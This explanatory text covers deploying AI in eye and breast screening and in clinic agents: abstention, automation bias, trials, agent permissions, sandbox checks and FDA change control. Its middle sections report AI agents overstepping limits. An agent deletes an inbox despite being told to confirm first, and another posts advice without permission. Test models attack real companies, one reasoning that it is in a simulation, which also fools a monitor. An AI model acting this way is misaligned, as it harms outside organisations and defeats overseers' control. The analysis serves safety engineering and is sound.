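A model can decline to answer some cases, which researchers call abstention. The device company built one that could return "I don't know" when it was uncertain about a photograph. (Estimating that uncertainty is a separate problem, covered earlier with conformal prediction.) Two numbers describe the result: coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers, and the error rate among those cases. Coverage has a different meaning in conformal prediction.

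Suppose a model would make errors on 100 of 10,000 photographs if it answered them all. It abstains on the 1,000 it is least certain about, which include 90 of those 100. Coverage is 90%, and the error rate among answered cases falls from 1% to 10/9,000, or 0.11%.

Patients, however, are affected by errors in all 10,000 photographs. If people get 3% of the 1,000 passed photographs wrong, they make 30 errors, and the total is 40. If they get 10% wrong, the total is 110, which is worse than letting the model answer everything. Abstention reduces the total only if people get fewer than 9% of the passed photographs wrong. These are the hardest photographs, so people's error rate on them could be far higher than their average. A team that uses the average could introduce abstention and make the service less safe without noticing.

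The director said that the company's version handled 90% of images automatically, left 10% to the customer and would eventually be "100% accurate". That could be true only if the model made no mistakes on the images it handled and customers made none on the rest. Some customers were unhappy about handling one image in ten. By the director's rough figures, automating those as well would lead to errors on about one image in 100.

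These customers may have a point, even if they seem careless. The company could offer them other settings, such as those in this invented table, where people misjudge 3% of the photographs passed to them.

| Photographs passed to people | Errors left in the model's answers | Human errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 500 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 60 | 63 |

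Passing 500 photographs to people instead of 1,000 halves the customer's work and adds only five errors. Passing 2,000 makes the results worse, because people get some easy photographs wrong that the model would have got right. A developer should show customers a table like this, using their own clinic's figures, before arguing about whether one in ten is too many. The acceptable error rate also depends on the kind of error. Crabtree and colleagues contrast mixing up left and right eyes with missing a brain tumour, and a customer might reasonably accept one error in 100 for the first task but not for the second.

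When a model abstains, somebody must also be able to take the case. *A human-centred evaluation of a deep learning system deployed in clinics* (Beede et al., 2020) describes how nurses in 11 clinics in Thailand used Google's eye-screening system. The system rejected about a fifth of the photographs as too poor to grade, often because the clinics had no dark room. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if a nurse could see nothing wrong in the image. Some had no easy way to travel, so the software's cautious setting placed a real burden on them. The technology has improved since 2020, but a development team can still ask how far patients would have to travel when its own model abstains.

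### Trials in breast screening

Randomised trials can measure a whole workflow, including how people respond to the model. The best-known example is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned women to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, the standard practice, or with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could also see the software's findings.

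This rule saves work while ensuring that a radiologist still reads every mammogram. If a tenth of 10,000 mammograms score 10, the radiologists make 11,000 readings instead of 20,000, or 45% fewer. The trial reported a 44% reduction.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the results for the first 80,033 women. Radiologists detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. That difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.052), so the researchers claimed only that detection hadn't fallen. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. A later analysis, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises, found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%.

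Some cancers found by screening would never have harmed the woman, so interval cancers, which screening failed to catch in time, are a better test than the number of cancers found. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse. Sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. These results are strong, and much better evidence than a test on stored images. But they apply to one product in one country's programme, and they can't separate the effect of the allocation rule from the effect of showing radiologists the software's findings.

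*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set level, the case went to a meeting of radiologists even when both readers had cleared it. This is close to the "either" rule, with a panel to remove false alarms. This arrangement did better than ordinary double reading, but adding a third reader doesn't save radiologists any time.

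A hospital can't transfer results from one of these arrangements to the other, nor can it transfer results from a simulation to practice. In the study of Google's system, replacing the second reader in a simulation cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%, but the simulation couldn't account for radiologists becoming more careless or more careful when working with a machine.

### How the model changes its readers

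People who see a model's answer before giving their own may simply agree with it, a tendency called automation bias. To measure this, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only about 46%. A laboratory exercise probably exaggerates the problem, because no patient is harmed if a reader makes little effort.

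Automation bias makes the person's errors overlap with the model's, which reduces the main benefit of having two readers. In the earlier example with the "either" rule, the model wrongly clears 50 patients and the person catches about 42 of them. If seeing the word "clear" makes the person catch only half as many, missed cases rise from 8 to 29. Under the "both" rule, if the person overrules only 80% of the model's false alarms instead of the usual 95%, false referrals rise from 95 to 380.

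The mix of cases that graders see also changes. In the example, 5% of all patients are ill, but 19% of those the model flags are. A grader who sees only flagged patients may start to expect disease, or may pay closer attention. Either way, the sensitivity and specificity the team measured before introducing the model may no longer apply.

One remedy is to hide the model's answer until the person has recorded their own, as ScreenTrustCAD did. In England, secondary graders already work this way with the primary grader's result. But hiding the answer deprives the person of useful information, and MASAI got good results while showing it. A team that can't decide could try both methods with the same readers and count the errors.

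Loss of skill takes longer to appear and can persist when the model isn't there. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations before the introduction and in 22.4% afterwards.

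The obvious explanation for the drop is that doctors had come to rely on the AI, but the study doesn't prove it, because patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods. The later patients may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. The drop is still large enough to take seriously. If an eye clinic's graders stop reading ordinary photographs, they may be out of practice when the software fails and they have to read all of them. The clinic can set aside some sessions each month for reading without the model and compare the results over time.

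### Testing the workflow

Macdonald and colleagues recommend building up evidence in stages, which a development team can adapt for the eye clinic.

1. The team runs the model on stored photographs from consecutive patients and compares it with the clinic's readers. It calculates missed cases and false referrals for each possible position of the model, and measures how far the errors overlap.
2. The model runs beside the live service in a silent trial, where nobody acts on its answers. This exposes wrong thresholds and faulty connections to the clinic's records.
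3. The clinic compares care with and without the model, ideally by assigning patients or sites at random. Only this stage shows how the readers respond and how many patients reach the hospital.

After that, the clinic has to keep checking patients the model clears, since nobody else will look at them. England's 10% check is a sensible start, but it is slow to reveal a change in the model's performance. In the earlier example, the model clears 7,650 of 10,000 patients, including 50 who are ill. A 10% sample would contain about five of them, and a reader with 85% sensitivity would find about four. If the model's sensitivity fell to 80%, the reader would find eight or nine, an increase that could easily be mistaken for chance. With a 50% sample, the reader would find about 21 before the fall and 43 after it, which would be hard to miss. Macdonald and colleagues suggest a larger sample when a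 programme first introduces the software.

The clinic should also record how often its readers overrule the model. A falling rate could mean that the model has improved or that the readers have stopped checking its answers. To find out which, the clinic can slip in a few old photographs that the model is known to get wrong.

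## Setting permissions and safeguards

The eye-screening model produces a score, and a person or another program acts on it. An AI agent can act by itself, so the people who set it up also have to decide what it may do. Suppose the clinic wants an agent to book specialist appointments for the patients the clinic refers. The agent needs access to the referral list and the hospital's calendar. The quickest way to provide that access is to give the agent a receptionist's account, but this would also let it open every patient's notes and cancel other people's appointments.

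In this invented example, the clinic has five things to configure.

| Setting | Choice | Cost of the stricter choice | Sign that the setting is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and data | The referral list and free appointments, or everything a receptionist can use | The agent can't handle unusual bookings | It opens the notes of patients nobody referred |
| Instructions | A goal alone, or a goal with limits and reasons to stop | Somebody has to write them and keep them current | It guesses which of two patients with the same name to book |
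| Approvals | Whether it can act alone or must wait for a person | Delays and staff time | Staff approve requests faster than they could read them |
| Isolation | The live calendar, or a copy for testing | The copy may not have the live calendar's faults | A real patient receives a letter during a test |
| Logs | A record of bookings only, or of every action | More private data to protect and more to read | A patient reports a mistake before the staff notice it |

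Software can enforce limits on an agent's tools, data and network connections. Instructions are weaker because the agent may misread or disregard them. NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* reports that Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, told her agent to confirm with her before taking any action. By her account, it deleted her entire inbox anyway. It could not have done so if it had been permitted to read and label messages but not delete them.

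The usual strict setting for network connections is an allowlist, which blocks every address that isn't on it. Using one is standard advice, but the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, points out that a leading AI laboratory still listed such controls among its goals in 2026.

### How carefully people approve requests

Requiring approval for every action can overload the reviewer, who then checks each request less carefully. If the booking agent makes 200 requests a day and a receptionist spends a minute on each, the work takes three hours and 20 minutes. At ten seconds each, it takes about half an hour, but she can barely read them. If only ten of the requests are hard to undo, such as cancellations, the clinic could require approval for those alone, which would take her ten minutes at a minute each.

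The available data on approvals come mostly from programmers. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of the permission requests made by the company's programming agent. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent work without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some had probably switched from approving each step to watching the agent work.

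Neither figure shows how often people approve a request without reading it. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a careful reader would also approve 93%. The clinic can measure carelessness directly by adding requests that staff should refuse, using a copy of the calendar so that a wrong approval does no damage. If staff approve five of 20 such requests, they are missing a quarter of the bad ones.

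TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that companies will soon run thousands of agents and that human approval isn't always recommended. At that scale, companies have to rely mostly on limits enforced by software.

### Tests that reached real organisations

Irregular, a security company, tests AI models before their release. In one kind of test, it asks a model to attack a fictional company on a closed network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off some of the usual safeguards for these tests to see what the model could do without them. This makes isolating the network more important than it would be in ordinary use.

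During such tests, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta reached the internet, and some entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three cases the company found, in a review of 141,006 test runs. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database containing several hundred rows of data from a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed anything.

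Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious.

The other developers reported similar events. According to OpenAI (2026), one of its models entered a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. Financial Express' *How Google Gemini hacked 3 companies during AI safety tests* reports that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies in May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said its case involved neither an escape from a secure test environment nor an advanced attack.

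In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told a conference that the isolation had not been set up as intended for these tests. Bloomberg reports that he blamed the faulty configuration on human error and time pressure, and said the models had not subverted any safeguards. The fix was "actually very straightforward" and took less than a day.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, reports that developers typically want results within 48 to 72 hours, and that a round of tests includes thousands of simulations. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a round of 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one incident. Someone who then read 100 of the 5,000 transcripts at random would have only a 2% chance of finding any particular incident.

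Irregular attributes the problem to a single test scenario, whose fictional company name matched a real web address. But Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different scenario, and Google's incidents involved three companies with the same names as fictional ones. Changing one name would therefore not have been enough. The open connection made every such match dangerous, and in two of Anthropic's cases the model reached real systems without one.

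### Configuration or conduct

In its July account, Anthropic largely agreed with Lahav, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' training (the harness is the software that runs a model through a test). Irregular went further and argued that the incident in its scenario showed nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. The best evidence for this side is that a closed connection would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, as Anthropic still believes.

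In July, Anthropic relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It revised its view in September, and now also blames the models' biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and their recklessness in pursuing the task.

The new assessment rests partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system.

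Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the test included it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might therefore have stopped Opus 4.7, but would have been a poor defence against Mythos 5.

A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, had already criticised the July account. It pointed out that Mythos 5 had reached the correct conclusion and then reasoned its way out of it. It also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim that the usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents, because the company was withholding its logs. Anthropic has since released the transcript of the Mythos 5 run and given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for an investigation. METR's November report on AI research at Anthropic is separate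 from that investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* explains.

Anthropic's revised account is more convincing than its first because experiments support it and because it goes against the company's interest in defending its models. It doesn't contradict what Lahav said about the isolation. The open connection made the incidents possible, and the models' conduct affected how far the incidents went.

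Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it recognised that the companies were real, and that Google didn't need to announce the incidents because its safety measures had worked. But Gemini had already entered the companies' systems by then. Three stops are also weak evidence of reliability, since a model that stopped only 37% of the time would still have a 5% chance of stopping three times in a row. An internal Anthropic model also stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

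Newer models may behave better. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the models wrote, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the networks the models could attack and named several systems they could not, but didn't specify how they could use the internet. AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. Instructions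 about targets were not enough, and an allowlist could have permitted the downloads while blocking most other connections.

### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. Another engineer used an AI agent to analyse it, and the agent posted an answer without asking the engineer for permission. The answer was wrong. An employee followed it and exposed sensitive company and user data to unauthorised staff for about two hours, according to NDTV. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

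NDTV describes the agent as rogue. Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, replied that the agent had only answered a question, that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and that other checks would have prevented the exposure. She added that "no user data was mishandled". In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, said the agent could cause a breach without special access if a person trusted its output.

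Clayton is right that a person made the change, but the agent shouldn't have posted without permission, and its advice was wrong. These faults have different remedies. If the agent had needed approval to post, the engineer could have caught the mistake, though an engineer who trusted the agent might have approved the answer anyway. Radiologists make the same kind of error when they accept a model's wrong suggestion.

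A more reliable safeguard would be to require a second person to approve any change to who can see user data. This would guard against bad advice whether it came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual. It would also delay legitimate changes, including urgent repairs, but the company could limit the delays by requiring approval only for changes that give more people access.

### One mistake behind several barriers

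Teams often add a second barrier in case the first fails. How much the second helps depends on whether the same mistake can disable both.

Suppose a test network has a firewall that blocks outside connections and a separate rule that stops the agent's computer from making them, and that people set each of these barriers wrongly in 1 run in 100. If the mistakes are independent, both barriers fail in 1 run in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But if one template configures both barriers and the mistakes are in the template, both fail in 1 run in 100, which is 100 times as often.

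Most real cases fall in between. Suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from the shared template and the rest are independent. The template then disables both barriers in 1 run per 1,000. Each barrier also fails for its own reasons in 0.9% of runs, so independent failures coincide in about 0.08 runs per 1,000 (0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081). The total is about 1.1 runs per 1,000, or 11 times the figure if all failures were independent. Engineers call failures that share a source common-cause failures. To reduce them, the team has to find what the barriers share, because adding a third barrier from the same template would help very little.

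The Irregular tests had a shared cause of this kind. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, and developers thought it safe to switch off the usual safeguards because they assumed the network was closed. That assumption was false, so the instructions were misleading and the safeguards were missing.

A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it watches. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have detected its three main incidents. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion. Other monitors, designed to block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in Anthropic's tests. The automatic approval system in Anthropic's programming product would have blocked two of the three incidents.

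Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. A team can apply the same test to its barriers by asking which single error in a template, password or assumption would disable all of them.

### Checking the barriers before a run

Anthropic acknowledges in its July account that carefully validating every route to the internet and monitoring the logs live would have helped expose the problem sooner. A team can make this a routine to complete before the agent starts.

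1. **Agree on the limits in writing.** The developer and the tester list every address, account and tool that the agent may use, who watches the logs, and what will stop the run. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, so both sides need to approve the same list.
2. **Check the names.** Irregular checked its fictional company name when it built the scenario, but people register new web addresses all the time, so it now recommends checking again before each run. A safer option is an address ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it. The drawback is that the model may recognise the target as fictional.
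3. **Test that each barrier blocks.** From the agent's computer, with no agent running, the team tries to reach a harmless outside address that it owns. The attempt should fail. If there are two barriers, this shows only that at least one works, so the team opens each in turn and tests the other. It also tries a permitted connection, because a computer with its cable unplugged would pass every blocking test.
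4. **Have a second person confirm.** This person starts from the written list and repeats the tests. Reading the first person's results isn't enough, since a mistake in the test would mislead both of them.
5. **Stop on the first unexpected connection.** Software halts the run when the agent contacts an address that isn't on the list, and a person finds out why before restarting it.

The second person's independence matters for the same reason as the barriers' independence. In the invented example, the faulty template leaves both barriers open in 10 runs out of 1,000. If the blocking test finds 90% of these, one is left. A second person who finds 80% of what the test missed reduces that to 0.2 per 1,000, while one who only signs the first result leaves it unchanged.

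The final step also avoids a difficulty with monitoring. Irregular explains that its models are supposed to attack something, so its logs are full of suspicious activity and ordinary security software raises alarms about legitimate work. A rule about addresses only compares each address with the list, so it doesn't depend on detecting whether an action looks like an attack. It can still miss a harmful message sent through a permitted address, so the team should keep the list short and review what passes through it.

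Nobody can repeat all of this by hand for thousands of simulations, but software can run the blocking tests at the start of each one, while the second person checks each template and every change to it. If the manual part takes ten minutes, that is about 0.3% of a 48-hour turnaround. Skipping it can cause much longer delays. Reuters reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models for several weeks after the incidents and resumed them only after adding safeguards.

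The clinic's booking agent needs a smaller version of the same check. Before the agent starts using the live calendar, a staff member can use its account to try to open an unreferred patient's notes and cancel an existing appointment. If either attempt succeeds, the account has too much access, even if the agent behaved well in its trial.

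## Updates and changes after release

The clinic's booking agent could pass its access check on Monday and fail it on Friday if the hospital updates its calendar software in between. Other findings can also become outdated. The device company's director of research told Crabtree and colleagues that suppliers fix faults and send new versions, and that operating systems become obsolete. The company then has to check whether everything still runs on the next system, including the drivers that control the hardware. Sometimes a supplier goes out of business and the company needs a different component.

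A team can decide in advance which test results each kind of change puts in doubt, and repeat only those tests. This is more practical than repeating every test after every change, which would be safest but would soon lead the team to put off installing security patches.

| Change | Result that may no longer hold | Check to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of patients or a new camera | Sensitivity and specificity | Tests by group and site |
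| A supplier's new version | The list of models and what each one does | Questions to the supplier, then a rerun of saved photographs |
| A new operating system | Matching answers on every platform | The comparison of answers, and the drivers |
| A retrained model | Nearly all test results and proofs | The full tests, the threshold, and a comparison with earlier versions |
| A new workflow | The error rates of the model and staff together | A silent trial and a review of cleared patients |
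| A new tool for an agent | The limits on its access | The blocking tests |

The developer may never hear about some of these changes. It can require suppliers to announce new versions, but it also needs the clinic to report a new camera or a different order of readers.

### Freezing the model

The company's project manager said that regulators might approve machine learning for medical devices if the maker trained the model and then "cemented" it. She saw a huge risk in a model that kept learning, because it could change its solution to a problem without anyone checking why.

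Freezing a model means that the clinic uses the same version the team tested. But the patients and cameras can still change, and known faults remain. If the team discovers that the model misses disease in people with cataracts, those patients have to wait for a new version.

A compromise is to retrain the model, test it and release a new frozen version perhaps twice a year. For eye screening this is usually better than continuous learning, because somebody can examine each version before patients depend on it. Continuous learning suits a spam filter better, since users correct its mistakes quickly and a single mistake does little harm.

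The burden of approval also affects the choice. The director said his company's regulatory department always asks whether a change alters the device's intended use. If it does, the regulator may want a clinical trial and a new application, which can take up to a year and a half. That gives a company a reason to keep a mediocre model, or to describe a change as smaller than it is.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

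A predetermined change control plan lets a company avoid a new application for each update. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the company can then make the changes in it without asking again. The agency described the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, which the FDA issued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts:

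1. **A description of the changes.** The 2024 text recommends a small number of specific changes that the company can test. They might include retraining on new data, supporting another make of camera or moving to a new operating system. The device's intended use has to stay the same.
2. **A protocol for making them.** This covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass mark in advance and keeps the test data away from the developers.
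3. **An assessment of their effects.** The company describes the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

For the eye-screening system, a plan might allow a second make of camera. The protocol could require 2,000 new photographs from three clinics, a sensitivity of at least 87%, and a notice to the nurses. If the model's sensitivity were 86%, the company would have to record the failure and hold back the update, unless it traced the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

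A company that departs from its plan will probably need a new application before it can release the change. If it releases the change anyway, the device may be illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it. Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the current edition includes a flowchart for deciding how to handle a change. The plan can also cover updates that software installs automatically, though the FDA considers these more complex and suggests strict limits on their range.

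### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has a similar arrangement for high-risk systems, which need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This means a change that wasn't foreseen in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. Crabtree and colleagues point out that predetermined changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications. A clinic that makes a substantial modification takes on the developer's legal duties.

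The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, 2 August 2028. Most systems on the market before the rules apply will come under them only if their design later changes significantly, which gives developers another reason not to change an old model.

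The definition also refers to a single change, so a developer could assess ten small updates one at a time and find none of them substantial. Crabtree and colleagues raised the same concern about change control plans.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the eye-screening model starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and the team approves any update that loses no more than 1 percentage point from the previous version. If ten updates each lose 0.5 points, all ten pass, and the last version has a sensitivity of 85%. Other rules would have stopped the decline earlier.

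| Rule for approving an update | Outcome | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 point below the last version | All ten pass, ending at 85% | Losses add up |
| No more than 1 point below the original | The third fails, leaving 89% | Later improvements have no protection |
| No more than 1 point below any approved version | The third fails, leaving 89% | Some real improvements take longer to pass |
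| At least 87% | The seventh fails, leaving 87% | Everything above the floor can be lost |

These outcomes depend on the team measuring sensitivity exactly, which it can't do. If two successive versions disagree on 3% of 1,000 diseased photographs, the 95% interval for the difference in their sensitivity is about 1.1 points either way, so a loss of 0.5 points is easy to miss. If the first and last versions disagree on 10%, the interval is about 2 points either way, and a loss of 5 points is easy to detect. Comparing new versions with the original is therefore better for detecting the decline as well as for stopping it.

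The FDA's 2024 guidance, which is not binding, recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the previous version. This addresses much of the concern that small losses will accumulate, but not all of it. If updates first raise sensitivity from 90% to 96%, the next 14 can each lower it by 0.5 points without leaving the model more than a point below the original.

A company that uses someone else's device as its precedent has to compare its own device with the version the FDA originally authorised, without any changes later made under the plan. Once the FDA clears a changed version in a later application, that version can become the precedent.

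### Simulated approval policies

Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated it for medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). They allowed each update to be up to 5 points worse on sensitivity or specificity if it was better on the other.

In the first simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that worsened alternated from one version to the next. Under a policy that tested each version against the last approved one, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Both stayed near 78% when the policy tested each version against the original instead.

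In another simulation, versions improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. Sensitivity started at 69.7%. It ended at 74.9% under a policy that compared each version with the original, and at 80.1% under one that compared each version with the last approved version. Comparing with the original worked less well because almost any version could outperform it, so that policy approved about 43 versions, including many bad ones.

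Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies that test each update against every relevant approved version. The policies also limit the errors that come from repeated testing. If each of 20 harmful updates has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The first policy sets a budget for the expected number of bad approvals over a period, and each new test uses up part of it. The second adds to the budget when the company proves that a version is better than the previous benchmark. Both policies did well in the two simulations above, with final results of about 78% and 80%.

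The stricter tests delay good updates. When a model improved steadily with more data, its average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% if every update was approved, 84.0% if each update was tested against the last version, and 82.5% under either of the stricter policies. A frozen model stayed at 57.4%, but it was trained on data from about 20 patients, so this exaggerates how much a mature product would lose by being frozen.

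The simulations show that accumulation can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in real devices. The error limits also depend on fairly stable conditions. When the better of two versions kept changing, the first strict policy did worse on average than keeping the original. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), presents policies for data that change over time.

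The most useful lesson for a small team is to keep the original and the best later version in working order and run both on new photographs with every update. That may mean keeping an old computer, since the original might not run on the new operating system. The team also needs a fixed minimum standard of performance, because a new camera could make every version equally bad. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

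### Monitoring when the truth arrives late

All these comparisons depend on knowing the correct answers. For one cancer blood test that Feng and colleagues describe, the correct answer is a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. Some patients never get a clear diagnosis, and the test itself affects who gets examined further. The eye clinic has the same difficulty with patients the model clears, because their eyes might not be examined again for a year or two. A team that releases an update every month could accumulate all ten small losses before the first diagnosis arrives.

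The clinic can watch several faster signals in the meantime.

- **Changes in the photographs.** The methods for measuring distribution shift need no diagnoses, but they also react to harmless changes.
- **Abstentions.** If the model normally declines 10% of 1,000 photographs a week, the clinic should expect between about 80 and 120. A week with 150 suggests a dirty lens or a new group of patients. A normal count is weaker evidence, because a model can be confident about unfamiliar photographs.
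- **Overrides.** A jump in the number of times staff reject the model's answer is a reason to investigate. Staff can be wrong too, so the count measures disagreement and not error.
- **Sampled review.** A specialist grades some recent photographs, which supplies correct answers within days.

A specialist can find more missed cases with the same number of checks if the sample includes more patients with doubtful results. In an invented example, the model clears 7,650 patients, 650 of them with scores just below the threshold. The specialist checks all 650 and a random 700 of the other 7,000, and finds 30 ill patients in the first group and 2 in the second. Each patient in the random sample stands for ten, so the estimate is 30 + 2 × 10 = 50 missed cases. A purely random sample of the same size would have found about nine of them. The clinic still needs the random part to catch errors among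 patients with scores well below the threshold, though the estimate for that group is rough because it rests on two patients.

Before releasing an update, the team should decide which results would lead it to withdraw the update and who can order the withdrawal. Otherwise it may spend weeks debating whether a month of bad results was due to chance.

### Whether monitoring finds the cause

Crabtree and colleagues object that monitoring after release checks compliance, while poor performance may come from how customers arrange their work. The earlier example of combining two readers supports this objection. If the clinic switches from the "either" rule for referrals to the "both" rule, missed cases rise from 8 to 118, but a developer who monitors only the model sees no change.

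The objection overstates what the law leaves out. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the developer to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, including data that deployers may supply. The stated purpose is to check compliance with the Act, whose requirements include accuracy and human oversight, so this monitoring could reveal a serious decline, though the developer might not learn the cause.

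To find the reason, the clinic has to record its workflow alongside the results. For each patient, the log could include the software version, the threshold, who read the photograph first, whether they saw the model's answer, and who made the final decision. If missed cases rise in the week the order of readers changed, the team can investigate that change first. Keeping the log takes little extra effort if the software fills in most of it.

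### How well hospitals and developers monitor AI

There is little evidence on actual practice. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals. Of those that used predictive models, 61% had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. The answers are self-reported and a single test could count as a check, so the share of hospitals that monitor their models continuously may be lower.

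In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined the FDA's database of harmful events and malfunctions and concluded that it was inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices. One difficulty is that a gradual loss of 5 points in sensitivity produces no single event to report.

Developers who control their own servers can miss faults too. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations failed to catch three problems with Claude. Researchers have also given the subject too little attention. Ziosi and colleagues left monitoring and review out of their survey of open problems to keep its scope manageable.

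The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about medical devices that use generative AI before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on these devices, which include chatbots that talk to patients. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), their prompts, information sources, safeguards and underlying model can all change after release. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that companies may also have to monitor the foundation model, a general-purpose model on which they build the device and which another firm may control.

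The FDA is taking comments until 19 October on the paper, which is neither a rule nor draft guidance. The paper's idea is reasonable for products that testing before release cannot fully cover. But patients would be safer only if monitoring caught faults quickly enough to prevent harm, and neither the hospital survey nor the study of the FDA's database shows that it does.
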